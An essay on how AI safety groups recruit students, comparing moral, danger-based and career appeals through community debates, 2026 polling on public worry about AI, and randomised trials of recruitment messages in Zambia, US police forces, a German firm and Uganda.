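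AI research as a whole doesn't fit this argument well. It became one of the most prestigious fields in science and attracted plenty of hype and some hopeless start-ups, yet progress accelerated. Perhaps AI safety could also make progress despite attracting opportunists. But users quickly notice when an AI model is bad, while safety researchers have no such test for whether their work will prevent a catastrophe, so a fashionable but useless project could last much longer.

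People who sincerely want to prevent a disaster can also want to impress their colleagues. *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field*, a very short post, complains that people in the field pursue research that looks good to their peers and neglect the boring work of lobbying in Washington. A moral appeal may keep out some people who only want money, but it won't stop the rest from competing for status.

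### What people in the field remember

Coefficient Giving has the best historical evidence that moral appeals brought people in. In 2023 its capacity-building team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them, without suggesting any answers, for the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports the answers from 329 people, including these:

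| Influence | Share who named it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Moral appeals evidently reached many of these people. The conferences were effective altruism events, and Singer still had 14 mentions half a century after his drowning child argument. But the two most common answers are hard to classify. The table doesn't separate effective altruism groups from AI safety groups, and 80,000 Hours offered career advice to people who wanted to do good, so its 66 mentions could be evidence for either career appeals or moral appeals. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, which is closer to risk framing.

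Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, so people who had found their own way in were probably less likely to take part. Of the respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding, but they may have thought of those more readily because they knew who was asking. Bergal says the team tries to correct for this when it uses the figures.

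The answers mostly reflect what influenced people from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. A career programme could hardly have scored well before it had many graduates. The survey is therefore decent evidence that moral appeals helped bring people into the field when it was young and had few jobs, but it doesn't reliably show which appeal would work best on a student today.

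The table also leaves out everyone who was put off. It would look the same if university groups had driven away ten promising students for each one they recruited.

### Guilt

*Moral Obligation and Moral Opportunity*, a 2025 dialogue on LessWrong, begins at a social event with Bob, a newcomer who accepts the basic argument about AI risk. He feels that something is wrong with him if he doesn't work on it, but he has no idea where to start. Alice, who works on preventing human extinction, tells him that she treats the work like a $5 note on the ground, which she was glad to pick up but nobody had to. The author finds that people are much more likely to stop thinking for themselves when something big and frightening feels like an obligation, and sees the same attitude in experienced effective altruists who are burning out. The author admits that the evidence for all this is "vibes and anecdata".

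One reader doubted Alice, arguing that if a community gives status to people who take up its moral opportunities and withholds it from people who don't, the opportunities are really obligations, and newcomers like Bob will notice. This seems right as a warning to organisers, because even if their posters never say "ought", Bob may still feel judged by the end of dinner.

Guilt may be useful. Julia Galef, in *Are you motivated by obligation, or opportunity?*, accepts that a sense of obligation can cause anxiety and burnout, and so reduce the help a person gives. But she points out that people wait in line, pick up their litter and do their share of the chores largely because they feel they must. Her impression is that thoughtful groups who try to help the world tend to move from obligation towards opportunity over time. That could be because members learn what keeps them going, or because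 those who felt most obliged burned out and left.

### Deference and conformity

A student who badly wants to do good but isn't sure how has an obvious reason to trust people who have thought about it for longer. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that in the early days he was influenced most by people he looked up to, who nudged him towards AI safety because they thought it was so important, and this turned out well for him. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had met dozens of people with experience in other worthy causes who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Someone replied that talented people also stay out of the field because they underestimate themselves, and that Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that applicants better suited to other work consider it, without discouraging those who would take a rejection too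 hard.

Friendship can add to the pressure. A student who had made most of their close friends through the group, as Adam Kaufman had, would risk those friendships by voicing doubts.

Moral appeals can also select for opinions that have little to do with AI. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Reardon describes a partly fictionalised retreat held by a former effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, whereas before 2023 he would have expected about 70%. He was shocked, and took it as a sign that the group was losing touch with its values. Someone who wants AI safety to recruit widely might welcome the change. One of his readers replied that the movement's "obsession with veganism" had always been among the things that put them off most. The grantmaker Claire Zabel has gone further, arguing that people don't need to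 be altruists to work on risks from AI.

Moral commitment also does not guarantee good behaviour. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set out to make money to give away and became one of effective altruism's biggest donors. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Bergal counts his actions among the substantial negatives of the work she supports, though she thinks the work has done far more good than harm.

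Employers can also abuse commitment. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* acknowledges that organisations sometimes use the mission as an excuse for bad management, which makes it hard for staff to disagree honestly. It recommends hiring more people who care, arguing that they will be more willing to challenge bad decisions. Some will, but challenging an employer is easier for people who can afford to lose their job.

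### Who can afford to care

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* gives the example of a neurosurgeon who can earn over $1 million a year and might turn down an offer of $200,000, even if that is more than the organisation pays anyone else. Refusing wouldn't make the surgeon greedy. Most of the outstanding mid-career people its author has met are happy to earn less for a mission, but at some point the pay cut becomes too large and they drop out.

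Students reach that point sooner if they have debts or relatives to support. Organisers who treat unpaid work as a sign of commitment are partly measuring how much money a student's parents have. Kokotajlo's sacrifice took courage, but even that was possible only because his family had wealth to give up.

A group can appeal to conscience and still pay people. Hobbhahn's grant made such a difference because he already wanted to do the work.

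## The case for presenting the danger itself

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of effective altruism, mainly for the sake of the long-term future. In July 2022 she wrote a memo for people going to a retreat, arguing that they were recruiting with the wrong ideas. Many of them had come to AI through effective altruism and longtermism and were taking newcomers along the same route, even though they were now mostly worried about technology that might arrive soon and kill everyone. Someone who believes that doesn't need unusual ethics to want it stopped. When Zabel (2023) published the memo as *EA and Longtermism* almost a year later, she held most of its conclusions more strongly.

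Zabel's alternative message was roughly that you and the people you love might die because a small group of people are being reckless with technology, and that it is "good and noble" to try to prevent this. This is still partly a moral appeal, of the kind found in films about saving the world, but someone can accept it without believing that people in the distant future matter as much as their own children. Zabel suspected that the older approach was losing people who found it too philosophical or didn't see themselves as do-gooders. They might agree with effective altruism and then do something that excited them more.

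### Two earlier versions

Neel Nanda, who had nearly gone into finance before his AI safety internships, made a similar case in February 2022. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, he argued that most of what effective altruists were asking people to do could be justified by two claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. He called these "really weird claims" and said newcomers were right to be sceptical, so he wanted to cut everything else from the introduction, since each extra premise gives people another chance to disagree.

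Nanda was already working full-time on AI safety. He cared more about people alive today than about people in the distant future, and didn't really identify as a longtermist. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists made almost no difference to what he should do.

Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made the point in deliberately inflammatory terms in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. A prominent forecast at the time gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they knew. Effective altruists, however, often began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as we do. Alexander thought philosophers motivated by that question should say so, but with other people he preferred to start with the danger, partly because their objections would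 then be about whether the danger was real. Matthew Yglesias argued similarly in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that existential risk seems important even without big philosophical ideas.

Alexander's point about objections is probably the best practical argument for presenting the danger itself. Suppose a reading group spends two of its eight weeks on whether future people matter morally. The students it persuades still have to decide whether AI is dangerous, and the others may leave before considering that question.

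### Would anyone starting now begin with altruism?

Zabel asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of their movement and then hearing the arguments about existential risk. She thought that teaching people effective altruism and longtermism first would then seem an overcomplicated way to get help, because people would have to accept ideas they don't need for the work. She also suggested that her readers might overrate this approach because they had come in that way themselves, it attracted people they liked, and some of them had gained status through their interest in philosophy.

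This is a good way to expose a habit, but it only shows what people guess would work, and they may be wrong. Someone starting afresh might also deliberately appeal to altruism, to find people who care whether their work reduces the risk. Zabel mentioned a related objection from some people, who particularly wanted those working on transformative technology to have altruistic and cosmopolitan values.

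She also conceded that some of the evidence was against her. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI or biology who had been drawn in by concern about existential risk alone, although this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had come from effective altruism, even allowing for how heavily recruiters had relied on it. Her fairly modest proposal was to move a medium-sized share of recruiting effort to the new approach for a few years, with plenty of experiments, while keeping the effective altruism route strong.

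### Which reason is the honest one?

Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on something more specific. A student might join to help the world's poorest people and then find that the organisers were hoping for an AI researcher. A group that presents the danger of AI from the start should disappoint fewer people.

One commenter, JBentham, thought the new approach could be dishonest too, if recruiters used reasons they didn't find most compelling themselves. Later that year, Tom Barnes made a similar complaint in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (2023). ("GCR" means global catastrophic risk, which includes disasters humanity could recover from.) He had noticed organisations moving away from the word "longtermism" and guessed that they were worried about public relations. He found it somewhat deceptive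 to sell people on one reason for doing something while wanting them to do it for another. Zabel replied that public relations wasn't her main concern and that she had drafted her memo in the summer of 2022.

Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher, is not a longtermist, and she objected to the assumption that everyone doing the real work was one. In her reply to Zabel, she said that she values herself and the people around her far more than strangers, and that the main case for preventing AI risk is that "otherwise we are all going to die".

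Vanessa could put that on a poster and mean it. An organiser who thinks mostly about the next million years could honestly use the same poster, since they presumably don't want to die either, but they should explain their other reasons when students ask.

Another commenter, Arepo, thought it misleading to recruit people by saying you want to stop them and their families from dying, and then to ignore nuclear wars and pandemics that would kill "only" 90% of humanity. The difference between a disaster humanity recovers from and one it doesn't may be enormous for a longtermist, but there is hardly any for the person reading the poster. Vanessa thought a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction by her standards. This seems a good objection to the phrase "existential risk". An AI safety group can mostly avoid the objection by talking about AI, as the commenter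 David Nash preferred, but it should then also take seriously AI disasters that fall short of extinction.

### What people in the field care about

Kuhan Jeyapragasan recruited students both ways, first running Stanford's effective altruism group and later helping to set up MIT AI Alignment. At MIT, the AI safety programmes attracted far more applicants than the effective altruism ones. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; "CB" stands for community building), he gave his impression that a large portion of the people working full-time on existential risk from AI, and perhaps most of them, are not motivated mainly by impartial altruism.

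He also thought, with low confidence, that the students most involved in AI safety groups were asking how they could most reduce the risk, rather than which problem was most intellectually stimulating. If he is right, students can learn to look for the most useful work without first joining a movement devoted to doing the most good.

These are one organiser's impressions, and he called the claim about motives anecdotal. A reader asked him what else could be motivating these people, apart from selfish fear for themselves or their families. Nanda said he found it easier to get his motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from being around people who made the work feel high-status. Vanessa was willing to work with talented people who didn't care about AI risk and just found the mathematics interesting. So even if most people in the field aren't mainly altruists, they may not have joined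 out of fear, and some might have responded to the career poster.

### Can a movement run on danger?

Nick Laing, replying to Zabel, doubted that danger would keep people involved. He argued that enduring movements, such as the civil rights movement, religions and socialism, have a rich philosophy behind them. He expected the existential risk pitch to get nods and "instagram likes" from people who wouldn't devote their lives to the problem.

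A movement can have a philosophy without making every recruit study it first, and people have sometimes organised very effectively because they were in danger. Many American AIDS activists in the 1980s were ill themselves or were losing friends. But AIDS was already killing people they knew, whereas students have to be persuaded of extinction risk by argument, and agreeing with a poster is easier than changing your career. Laing may therefore still be right about AI. He said he would love to be proved wrong and suggested that somebody try it.

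Jelle Donders's objection is harder to answer. People who join a movement to do as much good as possible will work on existential risk for as long as that seems the best way to do it. People who join specifically to reduce existential risk have less reason to reconsider, and Donders worried that a group of them could become dogmatic. Nanda had accepted this as a valid concern about his own pitch. He thought a movement based on that pitch might miss the next important cause, just as an early movement devoted to global poverty might never have taken up longtermism.

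Ollie Base made the same point by imagining that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and had simply told people that some charities were effective enough to be worth supporting. In that case, they might have taken much longer to notice the risks from AI.

Donders and Base give good reasons not to replace effective altruism everywhere, which Zabel didn't propose. Their argument has less force against an AI safety group, which doesn't need to be ready to change causes any more than a cancer charity needs to be ready to switch to malaria. Most recruits don't need to keep looking for more important causes, though some people do. Zabel partly persuaded Base, because effective altruists' priorities hadn't changed much recently.

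But priorities can also change within work on AI. Zabel could imagine that the wellbeing of digital minds might come to seem more important than preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals, and that the two aims might conflict. Someone who joined only to avoid being killed would have no reason to change direction.

William MacAskill made a related argument in a reply to Alexander. He wanted to promote goals instead of particular means of achieving them. If you tell people to eat less meat for their health, they may eat less beef and more chicken. If you recruit people by telling them that AI may kill them soon, and then AI progress slows for ten years, they may lose interest in the next problem.

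Self-interest could also lead people to want AI sooner. MacAskill imagined people who aren't longtermists learning how much advanced AI could benefit them, perhaps even through blissful digital immortality. They might decide the risk was worth it and become accelerationists, who want faster AI progress. This seems a serious problem for an appeal based only on survival. A 75-year-old who expects to die within 15 years might reasonably accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure for ageing. Students have more years to lose, so they should find that gamble less tempting. MacAskill recommended promoting both longtermism and existential risk, and seeing how each caught on.

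### Is self-interest enough?

The warning that AI might kill you sounds like an appeal to self-interest, but would self-interest justify a career in AI safety? Suppose, for illustration, that one person's career reduces the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. This would be the case if the whole field reduced it by one percentage point and the person contributed a hundred-thousandth of that. Suppose they also value their own life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use to decide whether safety rules are worth the cost.

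The improvement in their own chance of survival is then worth one dollar. But there are about 8 billion people alive, so the same career saves 800 of them in expectation, meaning on average over all the ways things could turn out. The value of the career depends almost entirely on how much the worker cares about everyone else:

| Whose survival the worker values | Value of the reduction in risk |
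|---|---|
| Only their own | $1 |
| Their own and that of 50 friends and relatives, equally | $51 |
| Everyone's, with each stranger counting one hundred-thousandth as much as themselves | About $80,000 |
| Everyone's, equally | About $8 billion |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the selfish case would still fail. Even someone a thousand times more effective would gain only $1,000 worth of safety over a whole career, and could lose more than that by taking a slightly lower salary for a year.

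*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* makes the common argument that AI doesn't have to be very dangerous to be the most likely reason you and your family die. That may be true, and it is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show how much difference you can make. Everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they worked for it, so a completely selfish person should hope that somebody else does the work. They would have more reason to vote for regulation, which takes little effort, than to work on safety themselves. Jeyapragasan saw this problem and wondered whether people who weren't altruistic enough would eventually notice it and leave.

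The third row of the table is more encouraging for Zabel. A person who cares 100,000 times more about themselves than about a stranger still has $80,000 worth of reason to take the job. So the danger justifies the career only for someone with some concern for other people, but that concern can be very weak, much weaker than anything Peter Singer asks for. Vanessa's attitude to strangers would probably be enough.

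People with stronger concern for others have to ask whether they could help more people in another way, a comparison that a student who simply wants the danger dealt with may never make. Two commenters on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* estimated the cost of saving a present life by reducing existential risk, and their answers differed by a factor of almost 30. One estimated about $9,000, which could save about two people if spent on malaria prevention. The other got $325 by supposing that $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, would reduce the risk by 1%. The first commenter admitted that there is little evidence about how much any project reduces existential risk. Counting future people would make this uncertainty matter much less, which is partly why effective altruists kept bringing them up.

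The selfish case can also work for someone who would earn as much in AI safety as elsewhere and like the work as much. They would give up nothing by choosing it, so even one dollar's worth of extra safety could tip the decision. But the salary would then be their main reason for taking the job.

Most people don't choose careers by doing sums like these, and fear may well be enough to get a student to a reading group, which takes only an evening a week. When the same student is choosing between jobs, organisers will probably need to appeal to their concern for other people or help them find a position that pays reasonably well.

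### Students who are already worried

In 2022, MacAskill could point to message testing by the research organisation Rethink Priorities as a reason to doubt the new pitch. People were asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last. Public opinion has changed a lot since then. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 31% in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

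These polls suggest that many students will already be worried about AI when they first see a poster, but not necessarily about the danger it describes. Pew found young adults concerned that AI will take jobs. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

The answers also depend on the question. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that only 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In an earlier YouGov poll, people expressed more concern about several specific causes of extinction, including AI, than about extinction in general, even though the general question covered all of them. Some of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll may therefore have been reacting to the suggestion in the question.

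Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction often don't treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title may be unfair to these voters, because people can care about a danger and still think they can do nothing about it, which would be nearly true for most of them acting alone.

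Concern about AI is also becoming more political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Talking about danger is attractive partly because people of every moral outlook want to survive, but a campus group that leads with the risk of extinction may now attract more liberals than it would have in 2023.

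Jeyapragasan suspected in 2023 that growing public attention to AI might make outreach about its dangers much less useful. Students who already think AI could end badly don't need to hear about the danger, but they may not know they could work on the problem.

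## Who applies: what recruitment experiments show

Joshua Clymer expected the offer of skills and papers to attract more capable students to AI safety. Supporters of moral framing fear that the same offer would attract students who don't much care whether AI is safe. Both could be right, because a better offer can attract several kinds of people. Almost nobody has tested this in AI safety, but researchers have run randomised trials of recruitment messages for health workers, police officers and engineers.

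### Who a career benefit adds

Suppose people compare a job with the best alternative open to them, and apply if

*prosocial motivation + career benefit > value of the alternative*

Prosocial motivation here means how much a person would give up to help others through this job. The career benefit is whatever the job does for that person. Talented people have better alternatives, so the value on the right rises with talent. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) uses a fuller version of this model that also includes the cost of applying and the chance of rejection.

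In a made-up example, prosocial motivation runs from 0 to 10 points, and a person's alternative is worth the same number of points as their talent. The employer then adds a career benefit worth 3 points.

| Talent | Motivation needed without the career benefit | Motivation needed with it | Motivation of the people it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 2 | Any | 0 to 2 |
| 6 | Above 6 | Above 3 | 3 to 6 |
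| 9 | Above 9 | Above 6 | 6 to 9 |
| 12 | Nobody applies | Above 9 | 9 to 10 |

At talent 2, the career benefit adds people who hardly care about anyone else, because their other options are not much better. At talent 12, it adds only people who care a great deal about others, because they have to turn down an alternative worth 12 points for a career worth 3.

The career benefit therefore helps an employer only if it hires the most talented applicants, in which case its staff are more able and no less committed. An employer who picks at random gets less committed staff, as does one who keeps hiring people of talent 9, since they now need a motivation of only 6 to apply.

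### Two posters in Zambia

In 2010 the Zambian government created the job of community health assistant. The assistants would visit households in remote areas, where religious groups and charities had been providing informal health workers, often volunteers. The government wanted two assistants for each of 167 communities, and it hoped that a civil service post with career prospects would attract skilled people. But the health ministry's director of human resources worried that once recruits saw themselves as civil servants, they might not be "connected to the community."

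Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. The career poster carried the words "gain skills and boost your career" and listed jobs that recruits could rise to, such as nurse and clinical officer. The community poster carried the question "Want to serve your community?" and offered the skills to prevent illness among family and neighbours. Both listed the same required qualifications, and neither mentioned pay, which the government hadn't yet set.

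This is very close to a test of career framing against moral framing, but the community poster wasn't purely moral because it also told readers they could become respected local leaders.

The researchers measured talent by school-leaving exam results, and ambition by asking applicants what job they expected to have in five to ten years. To measure prosociality, they asked whether applicants expected to stay in the community, and which of four pictures fitted them best. Each picture showed two circles, labelled "self" and "community", that overlapped by a different amount. Applicants might expect to stay only because they had nowhere else to go, so the researchers combined the two answers.

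| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per health post | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Interviewees aiming for a higher-ranked job | 25% | 19% |
| Exam score, average interviewee | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, average recruit | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Prosociality, average interviewee | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality, average recruit | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted abler and more ambitious applicants, but not more of them. These applicants were also slightly less prosocial on average, although that difference could be due to chance. Among the top-scoring applicants at each health post, the researchers found no gap in prosociality, while lower-scoring applicants who responded to the career poster seemed less prosocial. The model predicts this pattern, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish it.

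Local panels of five people then chose the recruits, giving the most weight to exam results. Being among the top three in exam scores raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for being among the top three in prosociality. When the researchers simulated panels that selected applicants at random, the career districts typically ended up with abler but slightly less prosocial recruits. The real panels avoided this loss of prosociality by choosing from the top applicants.

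### What the Zambian recruits did

All the recruits trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, so that any later difference in their work would come from who had applied and not from what they had been promised. To check this, the researchers asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards naming benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16% of their beans on a good future career, compared with 12% for the others, but this difference had almost disappeared after training. Both groups put the most beans on serving the community, 40% in the career districts and 44% elsewhere, so the career recruits showed little sign of the careerism the ministry had feared.

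They also did better work. Over 18 months, each made about 94 more household visits than the other recruits, who averaged 319. Their visits lasted just as long, and they organised about twice as many community meetings. In their districts, the number of women giving birth in health centres rose by 30% and the number of infants receiving polio vaccinations by 20%, relative to the other districts.

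The researchers then surveyed 738 households with young children. The share of children who were underweight was 21% in the community-poster districts and about 5 percentage points lower in the career-poster districts. That difference by itself is of borderline statistical significance, but the combined measure of health practices and outcomes was clearly better in the career-poster districts.

Exam scores and other measured traits explained only 44% of the difference in visits, so an admissions committee that only asked for better grades might miss much of the career poster's effect.

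Recruits from the community districts learned about the career ladder only after they had been hired, and they might have worked less hard if they disliked it. Ashraf and colleagues doubt this, because only 4% of those recruits left during training and the gap in visits lasted all 18 months.

### Police postcards

Linos (2018), in *More Than Public Service*, tested messages on about 22,000 registered voters around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Nearly 10,000 received a postcard that invited them to join the police and carried one of four messages, and the rest received nothing. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow Appendices* gives the results for 21,878 people. The applicant numbers in the last column are estimates that assume each message went to the same number of people.

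| Postcard | Share who applied | Applicants (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21% | 25 |
| Service: "Are you ready to serve?" | 0.32% | 8 |
| Impact: "What would it mean to you?" | 0.44% | 11 |
| Career: "Looking for a long-term career?" | 0.56% | 14 |
| Challenge: "Are you up for the challenge?" | 0.60% | 15 |

In this trial, career and challenge postcards worked better than no postcard, and the effect was even larger among people of colour. The difference between the career and service postcards was about six applicants, which could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't establish that career messages beat service messages, although people often read it that way.

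The Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool* adds that applicants who had received postcards did as well on tests as those who hadn't, and were no more likely to drop out of the hiring process. Eight of the applicants who had received postcards eventually joined the force. Linos (2021), summarising the research in *Nudging Diversity*, wrote that nobody yet knew, among other things, how many recruits stay beyond the police academy.

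The weak response to the service message is surprising because serving officers say they joined to help people. In the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019), 1,194 officers rated reasons for taking the job, and helping people in the community scored highest. The report suggests that potential recruits already know the police serve the public, so they learn nothing new from the message. People who want to serve may also have applied already.

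Something similar could be true of AI safety. Many people in the field came through effective altruism, but another altruistic poster might not attract many more like them. But novelty could also favour the moral poster. At a university where banks and consulting firms advertise all autumn, students may ignore one more poster about careers.

Results in other cities were quite different. In Portland, Oregon, a postcard headed "Your neighborhood. Your police." produced no applications, and one giving the starting salary of $60,840 did significantly better. In Washington, DC, men sent a challenge postcard picturing a male officer were less likely to apply than men sent nothing. A postcard picturing a female officer, which described the job as "your next step", tripled the number of women who registered an interest. The most successful postcards in Tacoma and South Bend were about belonging and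 about officers' lives outside work, which are neither clearly career appeals nor clearly moral ones.

Some moral messages also did well. In Los Angeles, the Behavioral Insights Team tried Facebook advertisements on people living in areas with many black residents, and the most promising ones invited them to help change policing. This also appeals to conscience, but it is less familiar than an appeal to serve. When the team combined results from Chattanooga, South Bend and Tacoma, the challenge message brought in the most applicants overall, but only the service message raised the proportion who were black.

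The trial in Fort Worth, Texas, may be the most relevant to a student group writing to its own mailing list, because the 11,561 people in it had already expressed interest in joining the police. Of those who received no email, 3.4% applied, compared with 3.6% after a service email and 4.0% after a career email. None of these differences was statistically significant. People who are already interested may need practical details, such as a date and a link, more than they need a reason to apply.

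### One sentence in a job advertisement

In *How to Attract Talent*, Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues (2025) worked with the German unit of a large semiconductor company. For a year they posted the company's technical vacancies in three versions, each for ten days, in random order. The career version added a line promising that "you not only grow personally, but also your salary". Another added a promise of flexibility, and the third added nothing. Every version listed both benefits further down, so the added lines only made them more prominent.

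Across 32 entry-level advertisements, the career line raised applications by about 34%, or roughly four per vacancy over a month. All of the increase came from men. The number of applicants from Germany's leading universities nearly doubled, and the number whom managers rated a good fit rose by 56%. The flexibility line raised applications by 44% overall and by 82% among women, but the evidence that it attracted better candidates was weak. Neither line clearly changed the number of applications for jobs that required experience, perhaps because experienced people already knew what the company was like.

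This is good news for Clymer, because one sentence about growth and pay attracted stronger young engineers. But the researchers didn't test a moral message or measure prosocial motivation, so the trial can't show what the company gave up, if anything.

The finding about women is also less certain than it sounds. Without either line, only about two women applied for each entry-level job in a month, so the career line could have raised or lowered women's applications by half without the researchers being able to tell. The researchers also showed the advertisements to 2,014 science and engineering students. Those who saw the career line expected more salary growth but a worse work-life balance, which is a plausible explanation for why the line might appeal less to some people.

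### When more money attracts the wrong people

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the trade-off the Zambian ministry had feared. BRAC, a large non-profit, was recruiting women in rural Uganda for part-time work that combined health visits with selling products such as soap and painkillers. The job was the same everywhere, but earnings varied widely, and the leaflets advertised different amounts. In some villages they said that recruits could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month, about $59. In others they said up to 30,000 shillings, or at least 7,000.

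J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports an average of three applicants per vacancy when leaflets advertised the highest earnings and two when they advertised the lowest. But women who had done voluntary health work were less likely to apply when the leaflet promised high earnings. Recruits from villages that received the high-earnings leaflet carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and were more likely to leave within two years. BRAC has since put more emphasis on volunteering in its recruitment.

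This is partly because readers drew conclusions about the job from the pay. The high-pay leaflet raised the share of women who thought that private goals came before social ones by about 7 percentage points, from 40%. The simple model leaves this out because it treats a career benefit as an addition to a job whose social value everyone already knows. If advertising the benefit makes the work seem less useful, the people who most want to be useful may go elsewhere.

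BRAC's recruiters also had only two or three applicants for each place, whereas Zambia's panels had about seven and could pick the best. Some of the women who left BRAC may have been disappointed to earn much less than 200,000 shillings, which would be a problem with the leaflet rather than with their motives.

Higher pay doesn't always deter prosocial people. In a 2013 study by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, cited by Ashraf and colleagues, higher civil service salaries attracted candidates who were better qualified and just as prosocial. Recruitment may also matter less than what happens afterwards. In Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found evidence that community monitoring and financial incentives mattered, but found little effect from recruitment (*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*).

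Some evidence also suggests that moral wording attracts able people. *Motivational signals in public sector job advertisements* matched German public-sector advertisements with a survey of 1,863 recruiters. When an advertisement appealed to the desire to help others, recruiters reported better applications and a better-qualified hire. Appeals to external rewards had no significant relationship with either outcome. However, the wording was not randomly assigned, and an office that explains its social purpose might also be a more pleasant place to work or run better interviews.

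### Five times as many applicants at MIT

In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Kuhan Jeyapragasan reports that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes after a similar amount of outreach. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students with significant research experience or top results in international competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, but very few such students took part in the effective altruism ones. He thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios. Someone at Carnegie Mellon replied that AI safety had attracted a lot of interest there too, and that few people went to both AI safety and effective altruism events.

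This matters to an organiser choosing a name for a new group. But it compares two subjects as well as two names, so it provides little evidence about career and moral wording. A student who enjoys machine learning would probably prefer a course about AI to one about doing good, however they were advertised.

Jeyapragasan was writing in 2023, after the collapse of FTX had damaged effective altruism's reputation and while AI was attracting much public attention. He thought the scandals had affected students at top universities less than he had expected, but he still saw effective altruism's reputation as one reason to favour AI safety groups.

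The MIT figure doesn't show that career wording attracts students, because it would look the same even if that wording put students off and the subject of AI more than made up for it. There would be evidence about framing if an effective altruism group had emailed half the campus about internships and the other half about helping people, and five times as many students had answered the first email.

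### Would the Zambian result hold in AI safety?

Whether a career appeal brings an AI safety group less committed members probably depends on how selective the group is. A group that accepts more than half its applicants, as Harvard and MIT did in 2022, will get members close to the average applicant, and in Zambia the career appeal seemed to attract applicants who were less prosocial on average. SPAR gets thousands of applications, so it has many more people to choose from.

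But having many applicants helps only if the selectors can tell who is good. The Zambian panels had national exam results, while someone looking for promising safety researchers may have little more than an application form. Many student organisers prefer to select for motivation anyway. That could keep careerists out if organisers can recognise them, but applicants who have just read about jobs have a good reason to sound motivated.

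How steeply pay rises with talent could be a bigger problem. Ashraf and colleagues expect the most talented applicants to be the most prosocial only if the job rewards ability less than the alternatives do, which they call their most important condition. Zambia's community health assistants started on $290 a month regardless of ability, while some AI companies offer technical safety researchers the million-dollar packages that William MacAskill described.

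In the earlier example, suppose the career benefit is still 3 points for someone of talent 6 but 10 points for someone of talent 12. The person of talent 6 needs a prosocial motivation above 3 to apply, while the person of talent 12 now needs only 2. The most talented applicants no longer have to be especially committed, so an employer who picks them may end up with people who would do any well-paid research.

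Much of the field doesn't pay like that. MATS pays all its fellows the same stipend, and government jobs usually pay far less than technology companies. The model might be more reassuring for this kind of work than it was in Zambia, because a gifted programmer has much more to give up than the people qualified to apply there, about half of whom were either out of work or working unpaid. But MATS fellows are presumably thinking about their next job as well as the stipend.

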